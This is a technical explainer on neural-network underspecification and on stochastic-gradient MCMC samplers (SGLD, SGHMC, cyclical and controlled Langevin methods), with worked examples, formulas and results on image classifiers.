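# Sampling distinct neural network solutions that fit the same training data

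## What makes two trained networks different solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, called the training data. Modern networks usually have more weights than the training data can determine, so many weight settings fit the data about equally well. Some of these settings give different answers on inputs unlike the training data. Training a single network produces only one of them. Researchers use sampling to try to draw many well-fitting settings, compare what they do, and estimate how common each kind of behaviour is.

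Researchers use three methods to study what makes two trained networks different solutions. Some draw weights from a probability distribution they chose in advance, which lets them say what share of solutions behaves in a given way. Some add random noise to the weights of one trained network, which shows what lies close to that network. Many repeat the training, which shows what that training procedure tends to produce. The three methods can give different answers for the same data.

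### Loss, solutions and seeds

The training loss measures how badly a network fits its training examples. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that loss, and repeats. SGD seldom reaches an exact minimum, and this kind of loss may not have one. So a *solution* here means a weight setting whose training loss is within a stated tolerance of the best loss found.

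The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. It determines the initial weights, the order of the examples and, if the method uses dropout, which units dropout switches off at each step. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds normally end at different weights.

*Off-distribution* inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Photographs with simulated snow are off-distribution for a network trained on clear photographs, as are retinal scans from one type of camera for a network trained only on scans from other types.

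### Different weights, same function

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output adds them, which gives |x|. Swapping the two units changes the sign of both incoming weights, but the output is still |x| for every x.

Reordering the units in any hidden layer, and reordering the next layer's incoming weights to match, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) write out the algebra in *Git Re-Basin* and trace the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of n units has n! orderings. By their count, a plain three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements, and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 10^55109.

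Other symmetries are continuous. If a hidden unit outputs max(0, input), multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the symmetries of networks with such units to build equivalent networks whose minima are arbitrarily sharp. It also shows that rewriting a function in other coordinates can drastically change the geometry of its weights without changing how well it generalizes.

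Counting the weight settings that fit the training data is meaningless because the count is infinite for practically every problem. Weights are real numbers, and if one setting is comfortably within the loss tolerance, so is every other setting in a small enough ball around it. One can instead measure *volume*, the share of weight space that solutions of a given kind occupy. Volume requires a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before looking at the data, because weight space is unbounded and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and shrinks others. Alternatively, one can choose a set of test inputs, group the solutions by their answers on those inputs, and count the groups.

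Two solutions are *distinct* when they compute different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) use a similar convention in *Deep Ensembles*, where "mode" means a unique function, whatever weights produce it. A single input with different outputs is enough to show that two solutions are distinct, but agreement on a finite test set does not show that they are the same function. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* that two networks can agree on every tested input while relying on different features in their internal representations, in which case there are other inputs on which their outputs would differ.

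### Disagreement, probability distance and barriers

Under the strict definition, almost any small change to the weights yields a distinct solution, so the size of the difference and the inputs on which it appears matter more than whether one exists. Accuracy is a poor guide to this difference, since two networks with 90% accuracy may make exactly the same mistakes or have none in common.

The *disagreement rate* is the fraction of inputs in a given set on which two networks choose different labels. Its possible range depends on the networks' accuracy. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the lower limit as the difference between the two error rates and the upper limit as their sum, or 1 if the sum is larger. Two networks with 10% error can therefore disagree on 0 to 20% of inputs. A disagreement rate of 15% would be high for them but low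 for two networks that are each wrong half the time. Fort and colleagues correct for this by dividing the disagreement rate by an error rate.

For more than two networks, one can average the disagreement over all pairs or report *ambiguity*, the share of inputs on which at least one pair disagrees. Adding networks can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so comparing it between groups of different sizes can be misleading.

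The disagreement rate counts only differences in the top label. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) gives the example of three models that choose the same class, two with probability 0.99 and one with 0.2. Their disagreement rate is zero. A distance between predicted probabilities captures the difference. One common choice is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences across classes, which runs from 0 to 1. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports it alongside top-label agreement when comparing sampling methods with repeated training. Another common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each prediction is from the average of the two. Both measures are zero only when the predictions are identical.

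The *barrier* is a different sort of measure, because it concerns where two solutions sit in weight space. Draw a straight line from weights A to weights B, compute the loss L along it, and see how far the loss rises above the average of the two ends:

barrier(A, B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

A *basin* is a connected low-loss region around a minimum. Researchers usually treat two solutions as sharing a basin if the barrier between them is close to zero. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) generally found no barrier between two runs that started from the same pretrained weights. *REPAIR* (2022) reports that the barrier is typically large between networks trained independently from different random starts.

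Two networks can have a large barrier between them even when they compute the same function. Suppose the earlier network that computes |x| has two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1. The original and the swapped version each have zero loss, but halfway between them both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 everywhere and the mean squared error is 1. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that at realistic scale, too, the line between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to cross a high barrier. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily large. For instance, a network that multiplies its input by 10 and then by 0.1 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 0.1 and then by 10. The network halfway between them multiplies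 by 5.05 twice, so its output is about 25 times too large.

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that nearly all of the barrier between independently trained networks is an artefact of unit order, so that most SGD solutions would fall into one basin after suitable reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that search for the reordering, and they brought the barrier to zero between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes. Later work extended the result to other kinds of network, including transformers. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ResNet result held only for networks with a particular kind of normalization and 16 to 32 times the usual width. In its own experiments with ResNet-20, the barriers stayed large after reordering at the ordinary width and at twice that width. *Simultaneous linear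 connectivity* argues that the evidence shows only that any two networks can be lined up with each other, which is weaker than one reordering per network that lines it up with all the others at once. The single-basin conjecture therefore has good support for pairs of very wide networks, but much less for narrower networks or larger groups.

Even where it holds, solutions in one basin need not be the same function, as a very small classifier is enough to show.

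### An example with two features

A linear classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes the score a·x₁ + b·x₂, and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Its training set has two inputs, (3, 1), labelled positive, and (−3, −1), labelled negative. Their scores are 3a + b and −(3a + b), so the training loss depends on the weights only through 3a + b. Either feature alone is enough to separate the examples.

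When 3a + b = 5, the classifier assigns probability 0.993 to the correct label on both examples, so every such pair (a, b) has the same loss, 0.0067. The new input (3, −1) shares its first feature with the positive example and its second with the negative one. Its score is 3a − b, which the training data does not determine.

To say how the solutions divide, one needs a prior. Let a and b be independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. Restricted to the line 3a + b = 5, the weights are

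a = 1.5 + 0.316t and b = 0.5 − 0.949t, with t standard normal.

Here t is the signed distance along the line from the point nearest the origin. Substituting into 3a − b gives the new input a score of 4 + 1.9t, which is negative only if t is below about −2.1. So about 98% of solutions follow the first feature and label the input positive, and the other 2% follow the second and label it negative.

The solutions (1.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 3.35), one of each kind, make identical predictions on the training inputs. The second is at roughly t = −3. On the input (3, −1), they assign probabilities of 0.98 and 0.15 to "positive", a total variation of 0.83. The barrier between them is zero because 3a + b equals 5 all along the line that joins them. The |x| network was the reverse case, with identical functions and a nonzero barrier.

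Gradient descent from zero weights never finds the minority. Each training input is a multiple of (3, 1), so every gradient is too, and the weights move straight out from the origin in that direction until they reach (1.5, 0.5). Every run therefore gives the new input a score of 4. In general, gradient descent from zero on a linear model converges to the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, a fact that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use in their analysis in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A sampler, which draws weights in proportion to the prior and their fit to the data, would find both the 98% and the 2%.

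Random starting weights spread the runs out only as far as the starting distribution allows, because training never changes t. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the final score is about 4 + 0.19t and practically no run follows the second feature. The sampler's proportions also depend on the choice of prior, not just on the data. With a prior three times as wide, the second feature's share rises from 2% to 24%.

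### Underspecification and the Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that most finite datasets admit many different models of about equal accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a chosen class whose training loss is within a tolerance of the best. They measure the set's size by counting its models if the class is discrete, and by its volume under a prior otherwise. Their set contains functions, while the definition of a solution used here refers to weights, but the idea is the same.

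D'Amour and colleagues, approaching the question from engineering, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate of infections, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Many pairs of rates have the same difference, so they fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude. The growth rate plays the same role as 3a + b in the classifier.

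"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from the more familiar failure in which the training data rewards a misleading cue. That failure should give identically trained networks the same defect, whereas underspecification shows up as variation between runs. To test for this variation, the paper used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of those images. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unfamiliar settings.

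Nearly all of that jump goes with a rise in errors. The networks were right on only 26% of ObjectNet images, and the ratio of disagreement rate to error rate is similar on the two datasets, at 0.66 for ImageNet and 0.69 for ObjectNet. The results on corrupted images are stronger evidence that the networks differ. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy across networks was 2.4 percentage points, more than twenty times the figure for clean ones, and a network's accuracy on clean images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

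A source of randomness that produces more solutions does not necessarily produce more varied ones. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: initial weights, data order or dropout. They then kept the networks whose test accuracy was close to the best in the pool. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks in this group than varying the data order or dropout, but their predictions disagreed more. They call the group an *empirical* Rashomon set because it can contain only models that their training procedure reached.

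## How stochastic-gradient samplers draw solutions

A short formula gave the share of each kind of solution for the two-feature classifier, but no such formula exists for a network with thousands or millions of weights. A sampler instead produces a long sequence of weight settings, each a small random change from the one before. The rule for these changes makes the sequence visit each region of weight space in proportion to its probability. Statisticians call this sequence a Markov chain, and the general technique Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

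### The posterior and its temperature

The probability distribution in question is the *posterior*, which multiplies the prior by how well each weight setting fits the data. Let θ stand for all the weights, p(θ) for the prior, and L(θ) for the average training loss over n examples. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, measured in units called nats, the network assigns probability exp(−nL(θ)) to the full set of training labels. Bayes' rule then gives

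posterior(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(−nL(θ)) = exp(−U(θ)), where U(θ) = nL(θ) − log p(θ).

Physicists call U the energy. Samplers often add a *temperature* T and draw from exp(−U(θ)/T). Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures favour low energy more strongly, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes minimization of U.

The factor n makes the posterior very sharp. Suppose two weight settings have the same prior density and their average losses differ by 0.001 nats, which would hardly show on a training curve. With 50,000 examples, their energies differ by 50, so the setting with the lower loss has a posterior density e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times higher. The other setting can still belong to the more probable region if that region is large enough, because a region's probability is its average density times its volume.

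### Building SGLD

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) comes from Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. It changes ordinary training by one term. Start with gradient descent on the energy, with step size α:

θ ← θ − α∇U(θ)

Computing ∇U takes a pass over all n examples, so SGLD estimates it from a random batch of b examples. It multiplies the batch's summed loss gradient by n/b, which makes the estimate correct on average, and adds the gradient of −log p(θ). Call the result g. Finally, SGLD adds Gaussian noise to every weight:

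θ ← θ − αg + √(2αT) · ξ, with each entry of ξ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The size of the noise has to match the size of the gradient step. To see why, suppose many chains run at once, spread along one weight with density p. The gradient pushes chains downhill, producing a flow of −U′p, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to empty ones, producing a flow of −Tp′. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel, so p′/p = −U′/T, which gives p ∝ exp(−U/T). This holds for an energy U of any shape, provided the steps are small.

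A single weight with energy U = hθ²/2 shows how small. The target distribution has variance T/h. Each update multiplies the weight by 1 − αh and adds noise of variance 2αT, so the variance settles at the value that satisfies v = (1 − αh)²v + 2αT, which is

v = (T/h) / (1 − αh/2).

With αh = 0.01, the error is half a percent. Doubling the noise variance would double v, which is the same as doubling the temperature.

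Estimating the gradient from a batch adds noise. If the estimate has variance V, a step of size α adds α²V to the variance, on top of the 2αT that SGLD injects on purpose. The chain behaves as if its temperature were T + αV/2. For n training examples and batches of size b, V is roughly n²/b times the variance of a single example's gradient. If that variance is 1, then with 50,000 examples and batches of 100, V is 2.5 × 10^7, and a step size of 8 × 10^−8 doubles the temperature from 1 to 2. V also differs between weights, so a step that is too large raises the temperature unevenly across them, and the chain no longer samples at a single temperature.

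Welling and Teh address this by shrinking the step size α during the run. Halving α halves the variance of the injected noise but quarters the variance of the batch noise, so the injected noise eventually dominates. They require that the step sizes have an infinite sum and that their squares have a finite sum. One such schedule makes α at step t proportional to (c + t)^−γ, with 0.5 < γ ≤ 1. The infinite sum lets the chain travel any distance and lets the total injected noise grow without bound, while the finite sum of squares limits the total batch noise. SGLD therefore behaves like ordinary training early in a run, when steps are large, and becomes a sampler as the steps shrink.

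Shrinking the step size also slows the chain's *mixing*, the rate at which it loses its dependence on its starting point and covers the whole distribution. Practitioners therefore often stop shrinking the step at some small value. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) notes that with a fixed step, SGLD settles into a distribution that differs from the posterior because of the finite step and the batch noise. Classical samplers remove such errors by accepting or rejecting each move according to the exact change in energy, but that test needs the whole dataset at every step.

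### Momentum, preconditioning and cycles

Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights a velocity. In the form used by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, each step moves θ by the current velocity v and then updates the velocity:

v ← (1 − η)v − αg + √(2(η − γ̂)α) · ξ

Here η is friction and γ̂ is an estimate of the batch noise, which the method subtracts from the noise it injects. A steady gradient g brings the velocity to −αg/η. With η = 0.1, the chain moves ten times as far per step as SGLD would with the same α, and it keeps going in one direction for about ten steps instead of wandering at random. Users often set γ̂ to zero, and the batch noise then raises the chain's temperature, as it does in SGLD.

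*Preconditioning* gives each weight its own step size. Suppose the energy curves 10,000 times more steeply along one weight than along another. If both use a step size small enough for the steep weight, the flat one takes on the order of 10,000 steps to stop depending on its starting value. Preconditioned SGLD multiplies each weight's gradient step and noise variance by that weight's own factor m. The factor cancels out of the long-run variance, so the target distribution stays the same while every weight mixes at a similar speed. The cancellation is exact only if m is constant. When m depends on the current weights, the update needs a correction term, which most implementations leave out.

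Neither change does much for a chain in the wrong basin. Zhang and colleagues observe that SGLD with shrinking steps becomes trapped in one mode, meaning one peak of the posterior, and they propose a step size that rises and falls in cycles. Each cycle begins with large steps and no injected noise, which is ordinary training, and ends with small steps and noise:

```
inputs: total steps K, cycles C, largest step size α0,
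        exploration share β, temperature T (normally 1)
P ← K / C, rounded up                  # steps per cycle
for k = 1 to K:
    r ← ((k − 1) mod P) / P            # position in the cycle
    α ← (α0 / 2) · (cos(π·r) + 1)      # falls from α0 towards 0
    g ← minibatch estimate of ∇U(θ)
    if r < β:                          # exploration
        θ ← θ − α·g
    else:                              # sampling
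        θ ← θ − α·g + sqrt(2·α·T) · ξ
        save θ
```

SGHMC updates can replace the SGLD update in the sampling stage. On a test distribution made of 25 separate Gaussian peaks, four SGLD chains of 50,000 steps stayed in peaks near their starting points, while the cyclical version found peaks they missed. Zhang and colleagues also ran the cyclical version on image classification datasets up to the size of ImageNet.

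Because of the restarts, the number of samples from each mode may not reflect that mode's probability. Within a cycle, the samples approximate the posterior around one mode. Large noiseless steps in the exploration stage then determine which mode the chain reaches next, and nothing in that stage makes the chain visit modes in proportion to their probability. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof leaves this stage out, and they weight the samples from different cycles afterwards to reflect their relative importance. The samples therefore combine two of the three kinds of evidence, since they are draws from a defined distribution within each mode but closer to the results of repeated training between modes.

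### How long it takes to cross a barrier

Suppose two basins are equally deep, and the lowest path between them rises ΔL above their floors. The posterior density at the top of that path is exp(−nΔL/T) times the density at the bottom. A chain that samples correctly spends correspondingly little time at the top, and it has to pass there to change basins. The expected wait between crossings therefore grows in proportion to

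exp(nΔL/T).

The step size and the widths of the basins and the pass also affect the wait, but they multiply it by factors that do not normally grow exponentially with n. For 50,000 examples, a barrier of 0.01 nats per example and T = 1, the exponent is 500, and e^500 is about 10^217, so no run will cross such a barrier. Momentum and preconditioning change the multiplying factors but not the exponent.

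With 100 examples, the same barrier gives a factor of e, about 2.7, so samplers can look excellent on small problems. Welling and Teh tested SGLD on a model with two parameters, two modes and 100 data points, and it reproduced the posterior accurately after a million single-example steps.

The exponent depends on the lowest path between two networks, and the straight-line barrier defined earlier is only an upper limit on the rise along that path. If the loss rises by only 0.0001 nats along a curved path, the factor at 50,000 examples is e^5, about 150, and a chain may cross many times. A chain that never reaches a reordered copy of its network misses no function, because the copy computes the same one. In the two-feature classifier, the two kinds of solution have no barrier between them. The calculation rules out crossing only where every path to other functions meets a barrier.

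### Why typical samples fit worse than the trained network

Samples from the posterior also sit above the bottom of their basin. Near a minimum, suppose the average loss is quadratic in d independent directions:

L(θ) = L_min + ½(h₁x₁² + … + h_d x_d²)

Ignoring the prior, the posterior makes each xᵢ Gaussian with variance T/(nhᵢ). The average of ½nhᵢxᵢ² is then T/2, whatever the curvature hᵢ. Every direction adds half a unit of energy at T = 1, so a typical sample has an average training loss of

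L_min + dT/(2n).

With 10,000 directions and 50,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.1 nats. The spread around it is only 0.0014 nats, so practically every sample lies close to that level, well above the minimum. If the trained network has a loss of 0.01, the samples have a loss of about 0.11, and the typical probability assigned to the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.90. Under a tolerance of 0.05 nats, the trained network is a solution but the samples are not.

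The count d should include only directions that the data constrain. If all 11.2 million weights of a ResNet-18 counted, its excess loss would be 112 nats, far more than the 2.3 nats of uniform guessing among ten classes. The loss hardly changes along most directions, and the prior limits how far the chain moves. If the prior has variance σ² along a direction with curvature h, that direction adds ½ · nh/(nh + 1/σ²) to the training-loss part of the energy at T = 1. This contribution is close to zero when the data barely constrain the direction.

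To cross the barrier in the crossing example, the chain needs about 500 extra units of energy in a single direction. With 10,000 directions, the chain is 5,000 units above the minimum, but that energy is spread at half a unit per direction, and the other 9,999 directions still hold their half units at the top of the pass.

### Lowering the temperature

Reducing T brings the samples closer to the minimum, since the excess loss is proportional to T. The same reduction divides into the barrier exponent. For 50,000 examples, 10,000 constrained directions and a barrier of 0.01 nats, the two formulas give:

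| Temperature | Excess training loss (nats) | Barrier factor |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.6 | about 10^6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 10^217 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | about 10^21,715 |

At T = 36 a long run might cross, but the samples would fit the data worse than guessing among ten classes. At T = 0.01 the samples fit almost as well as the trained network, but the chain stays where it started. In this example no temperature gives both a good fit and regular crossings.

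Researchers also lower the temperature because it often improves predictions on test data, which they call the *cold posterior effect*. They first suspected that the prior and the likelihood were badly matched. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for wider use of sampling, reports that later work traced much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood for classification. A cold posterior is a different distribution from the posterior at T = 1. Setting T = 0.01 is equivalent to counting every training example 100 times and, for a Gaussian prior, dividing the prior's standard deviation by ten. Anyone reporting the share of solutions with some property therefore has to state the temperature as well as the prior.

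The usual response to the crossing problem is to run several chains, each starting from a separately trained network. Sommer and Rügamer recommend this and report that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that produced that starting point. These chains sample the inside of each basin well, but if they never cross between basins, the training runs determine how many chains each basin contains.

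### Controlling the batch noise

Two methods from 2026 deal with the uneven heating that batches cause. One, described in *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), is a sampler with momentum and friction, like SGHMC. At intervals it pauses, draws many batches at the current weights, and estimates the variance of the batch gradient for each weight separately. It then injects only the noise that the temperature requires beyond what the batches already supply.

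The subtraction ignores correlations between the noise in different weights, because estimating them for every pair would take too much computation. To make this omission harmless, the method gives each weight an artificial mass. A heavier weight responds less to each gradient, so batch noise makes up a smaller share of its total noise. That share was 3% in the main validation runs. The sampler increases a weight's mass whenever its share exceeds a set limit.

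Zambon and colleagues tested the sampler on synthetic data with ten classes. Each class has a random string of 100 entries, each +1 or −1, and each example is a copy of its class's string with every entry flipped with probability 0.355. About a tenth of the examples are closer to another class's string. For a network with 11,160 weights, they could compare the sampler with hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the full dataset and an accept-or-reject test. The two methods' averages for training loss, training error and squared weight norm agreed to within about 2%, with slightly larger differences at low temperatures, where chains got stuck in local minima.

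Hybrid Monte Carlo was faster on the small network, but with about a million weights and five million examples, both it and SGHMC barely left their starting points in the time available. The controlled sampler and preconditioned SGLD both moved as far as independent samples would lie from each other, although preconditioned SGLD's squared weight norm was about 30% higher. Distance in weight space is weak evidence that the sampled networks compute different functions, since weights can change a lot and leave the function almost unchanged. Zambon and colleagues did not measure how often their samples disagreed on test inputs.

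Their temperature divides the average loss instead of the total, so multiplying it by the number of examples gives T as defined here. The large network's training loss rose abruptly at a T of about 1. At T = 0.5, the samples misclassified 1.4% of the training data and 17% of the test data. Between about 1 and 5, the test error was close to 11.3%, against 11.2% for ordinary training stopped at the best moment. The low temperature raised the test error because fitting the training data closely meant memorizing the examples that resembled the wrong class.

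The safe range differs between datasets. In a preprint of the same work, Zambon and colleagues sampled a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, each reduced to 100 binary features. Test error stayed near 20% at temperatures from 0.003 to 0.03, with no sign of overfitting. On MNIST's handwritten digits, at a temperature of about 0.03, the controlled sampler's best test error for a plain network averaged 1.89%, compared with 2.46% for preconditioned SGLD and 1.87% for ordinary training. For a convolutional network, ordinary training was clearly better, at 0.62% compared with 0.82% for the controlled sampler and 0.79% for preconditioned SGLD.

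Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, instead use the batch noise as the sampler's only noise. In microcanonical Langevin dynamics, the weights move at constant speed. The gradient and the noise change only their direction, and the total energy, which here includes a term for the motion, stays fixed. Earlier work had proved that, with exact gradients, the long-run distribution equals the posterior for noise of any strength, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction. Sommer and colleagues extend the proof to batch noise in the limit of small steps and also prove that uneven noise gives the wrong distribution.

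Batch noise in real networks varies widely across weights, so some samplers keep a running estimate of its standard deviation for each weight and rescale the weights to even it out. In a test on a stretched ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise added, rescaling reduced the squared bias of the sampled variances from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.184 for SGLD. The rescaling is approximate because it ignores correlations and treats the noise as locally constant.

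On larger networks the method still broke down, because a step size that was slightly too large sent the weights into regions of very high loss. Exact dynamics would conserve the total energy, so any change during a step is numerical error. The final method rejects a step whose error exceeds the 98th percentile of a distribution fitted to recent errors, and it adjusts the step size in the same way. A version without the rejection rule ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes.

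Sommer and colleagues call the complete method, run as several chains from separately trained networks, a stochastic microcanonical Langevin ensemble. With eight chains of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging the samples' predictions gave 91.4% accuracy, against 90.0% for a *deep ensemble* of eight independently trained networks and 91.0% for SGHMC. Cyclical SGLD did equally well. With four chains of a 22-million-weight vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the method reached 77.3% and the deep ensemble 76.9%. The probabilities it assigned to the correct labels improved more than its accuracy did. On a small language model of 10.8 million weights, it outperformed the deep ensemble at every starting step size tried, from 2 × 10^−6 to 2 × 10^−3, whereas SGHMC became far worse when the step size was poorly chosen.

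These results show better predictions, but Sommer and colleagues caution that a sampler can achieve these without covering the posterior. They report one test of whether chains can cross the barriers between peaks, using a grid of 25 Gaussians. A single chain moved between peaks, and ten chains together found them all. The spacing and width they give imply a barrier of about one unit of energy between neighbouring peaks, compared with 500 in the example of 50,000 images and 0.01 nats. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can move between basins of a trained classifier.

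Mensch and colleagues instead use a sampler that moves every weight up or down by the same fixed amount. The gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so an extreme batch cannot move a weight far. In tests that included regression problems with 50 parameters, the sampler remained stable at step sizes and noise levels where SGLD failed.

### Checking a claim of many solutions

A sampler can save thousands of weight settings without leaving one basin, so the number of samples is a poor measure of how many different solutions it found. The chains should begin at several different points, preferably separately trained networks or random weights. Chains that all begin at one trained network may agree only because none has left that network's basin. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), a paper on MCMC diagnostics, recommends diverse starting points for this reason.

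A plot of each chain's loss on the full training set shows whether the chain has settled. A chain that starts at a trained network begins near the minimum, so its loss should rise by roughly dT/(2n) and then level off. Samples saved during the rise describe the neighbourhood of the trained network more than the posterior. Later samples count as solutions only if the loss levels off within the stated tolerance. Zambon and colleagues checked chains in this way, using three chains from random weights at each of two temperatures. A flat trace shows only that the chain has settled somewhere, because a chain stuck in one basin also produces a flat trace.

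Comparing chains can reveal that they settled in different places, and the standard statistic for this is R̂. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) describes R̂ as essentially the variance of some quantity over all chains pooled, divided by its average variance within a chain. If the quantity has variance 1 in every chain, and half of the chains centre on 0 and half on 4, the pooled variance is 5 (1 within chains plus 4 between their centres), so the ratio is 5. It would be close to 1 if all the chains sampled the same distribution. Most software reports the square root, and users look for a value below a threshold between 1.01 and 1.1.

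For neural networks, R̂ is better computed on predictions than on weights, and those predictions should include ones on off-distribution inputs. R̂ on the weights can be huge merely because two chains are in copies of the same network with the hidden units reordered. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used full-dataset Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive method with no batch noise, and found R̂ mostly near 1 for predictions but very large for some weights. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern on a small regression problem.

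Even when computed on predictions, a large R̂ is ambiguous. It may mean that the chains ran for too short a time, or that they found different functions, which is the goal when sampling distinct solutions. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) argues that a convergence measure for neural networks should not penalize differences between chains that come from visiting different modes. To tell the cases apart, *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) computes R̂ for every pair of chains and links the pairs whose R̂ falls below the threshold. Several linked groups suggest several modes, each confirmed by at least two chains, while a chain with no links may have found a rare mode or failed to mix.

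The method of Gu and colleagues needs many chains. If ten modes are equally easy to reach, an average of 2.7 out of 20 chains will be alone in their mode, compared with 0.3 out of 50. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the method on small statistical models with eight chains each. For a neural network, the chains would have to be compared by their predictions, because reordering the hidden units could by itself leave every chain isolated in weight space. If the chains form separate groups and their traces are flat and within tolerance, that is good evidence that different solutions exist. The group sizes show how much of the posterior each kind of solution occupies only if chains also cross between groups.

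## Image classifiers sampled by chains and by repeated training

Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups ran samplers on standard image classifiers and compared the results with those from repeated training. Most wanted better predictions or better estimates of uncertainty, but their experiments also show how much functions differ within and between basins. The networks were small by today's standards, and later work has changed some of the conclusions.

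### Cyclical sampling and its separate modes

Zhang and colleagues tested their cyclical sampler, which alternates large noiseless steps with small noisy ones, on a ResNet-18. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images in 100 classes. One run had four cycles over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They saved three weight settings per cycle, 12 in all. For comparison, they ran ordinary SGLD for 200 epochs, adding noise only in the last 50, and averaged the predictions of 20 samples.

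To show that the cycles had reached different modes, they mapped the weights of the CIFAR-100 networks in two dimensions, preserving the distances between weight vectors as well as possible. The 12 cyclical samples formed four clusters, while 12 samples from the ordinary sampler formed one. They also computed the test error along the straight line between pairs of samples. The error spiked between samples from neighbouring cycles but changed smoothly between samples from the ordinary chain.

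Both results concern the position of the weights. A network and its reordered copy would also lie far apart with a spike between them, so neither result proves that the functions differ. The test errors are better evidence:

| Method | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary SGD | 5.29% | 23.61% |
| SGLD, 20 samples averaged | 5.20% | 23.23% |
| Cycles without noise, one network per cycle | 4.46% | 20.83% |
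| Cyclical SGLD, 12 samples averaged | 4.29% | 20.55% |

A single cyclical sample had a higher test error than one from the ordinary chain, yet the average of the cyclical samples was clearly better. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes, so the cyclical samples must have been different functions. Averaging the 20 samples from the ordinary chain helped little, which suggests they made mostly the same mistakes.

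The table also shows that most of the gain came from the restarts. Snapshot ensembling, which uses cycles without injected noise, achieved more than four fifths of the improvement over a single network on both datasets. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and three cycles, snapshot ensembling and cyclical SGHMC both reached 77.1% accuracy, although cyclical SGHMC produced slightly better probabilities. The restarts do not sample the posterior, as the previous section explained. The samples within a cycle did not come from the ordinary posterior at T = 1 either, because Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature to a value from earlier work.

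The main advantage of cycles was that they saved computation. Four separate SGLD chains of 200 epochs each had an error of 4.15% on CIFAR-10, only slightly below the 4.29% of a single cyclical run that took a quarter of the computation.

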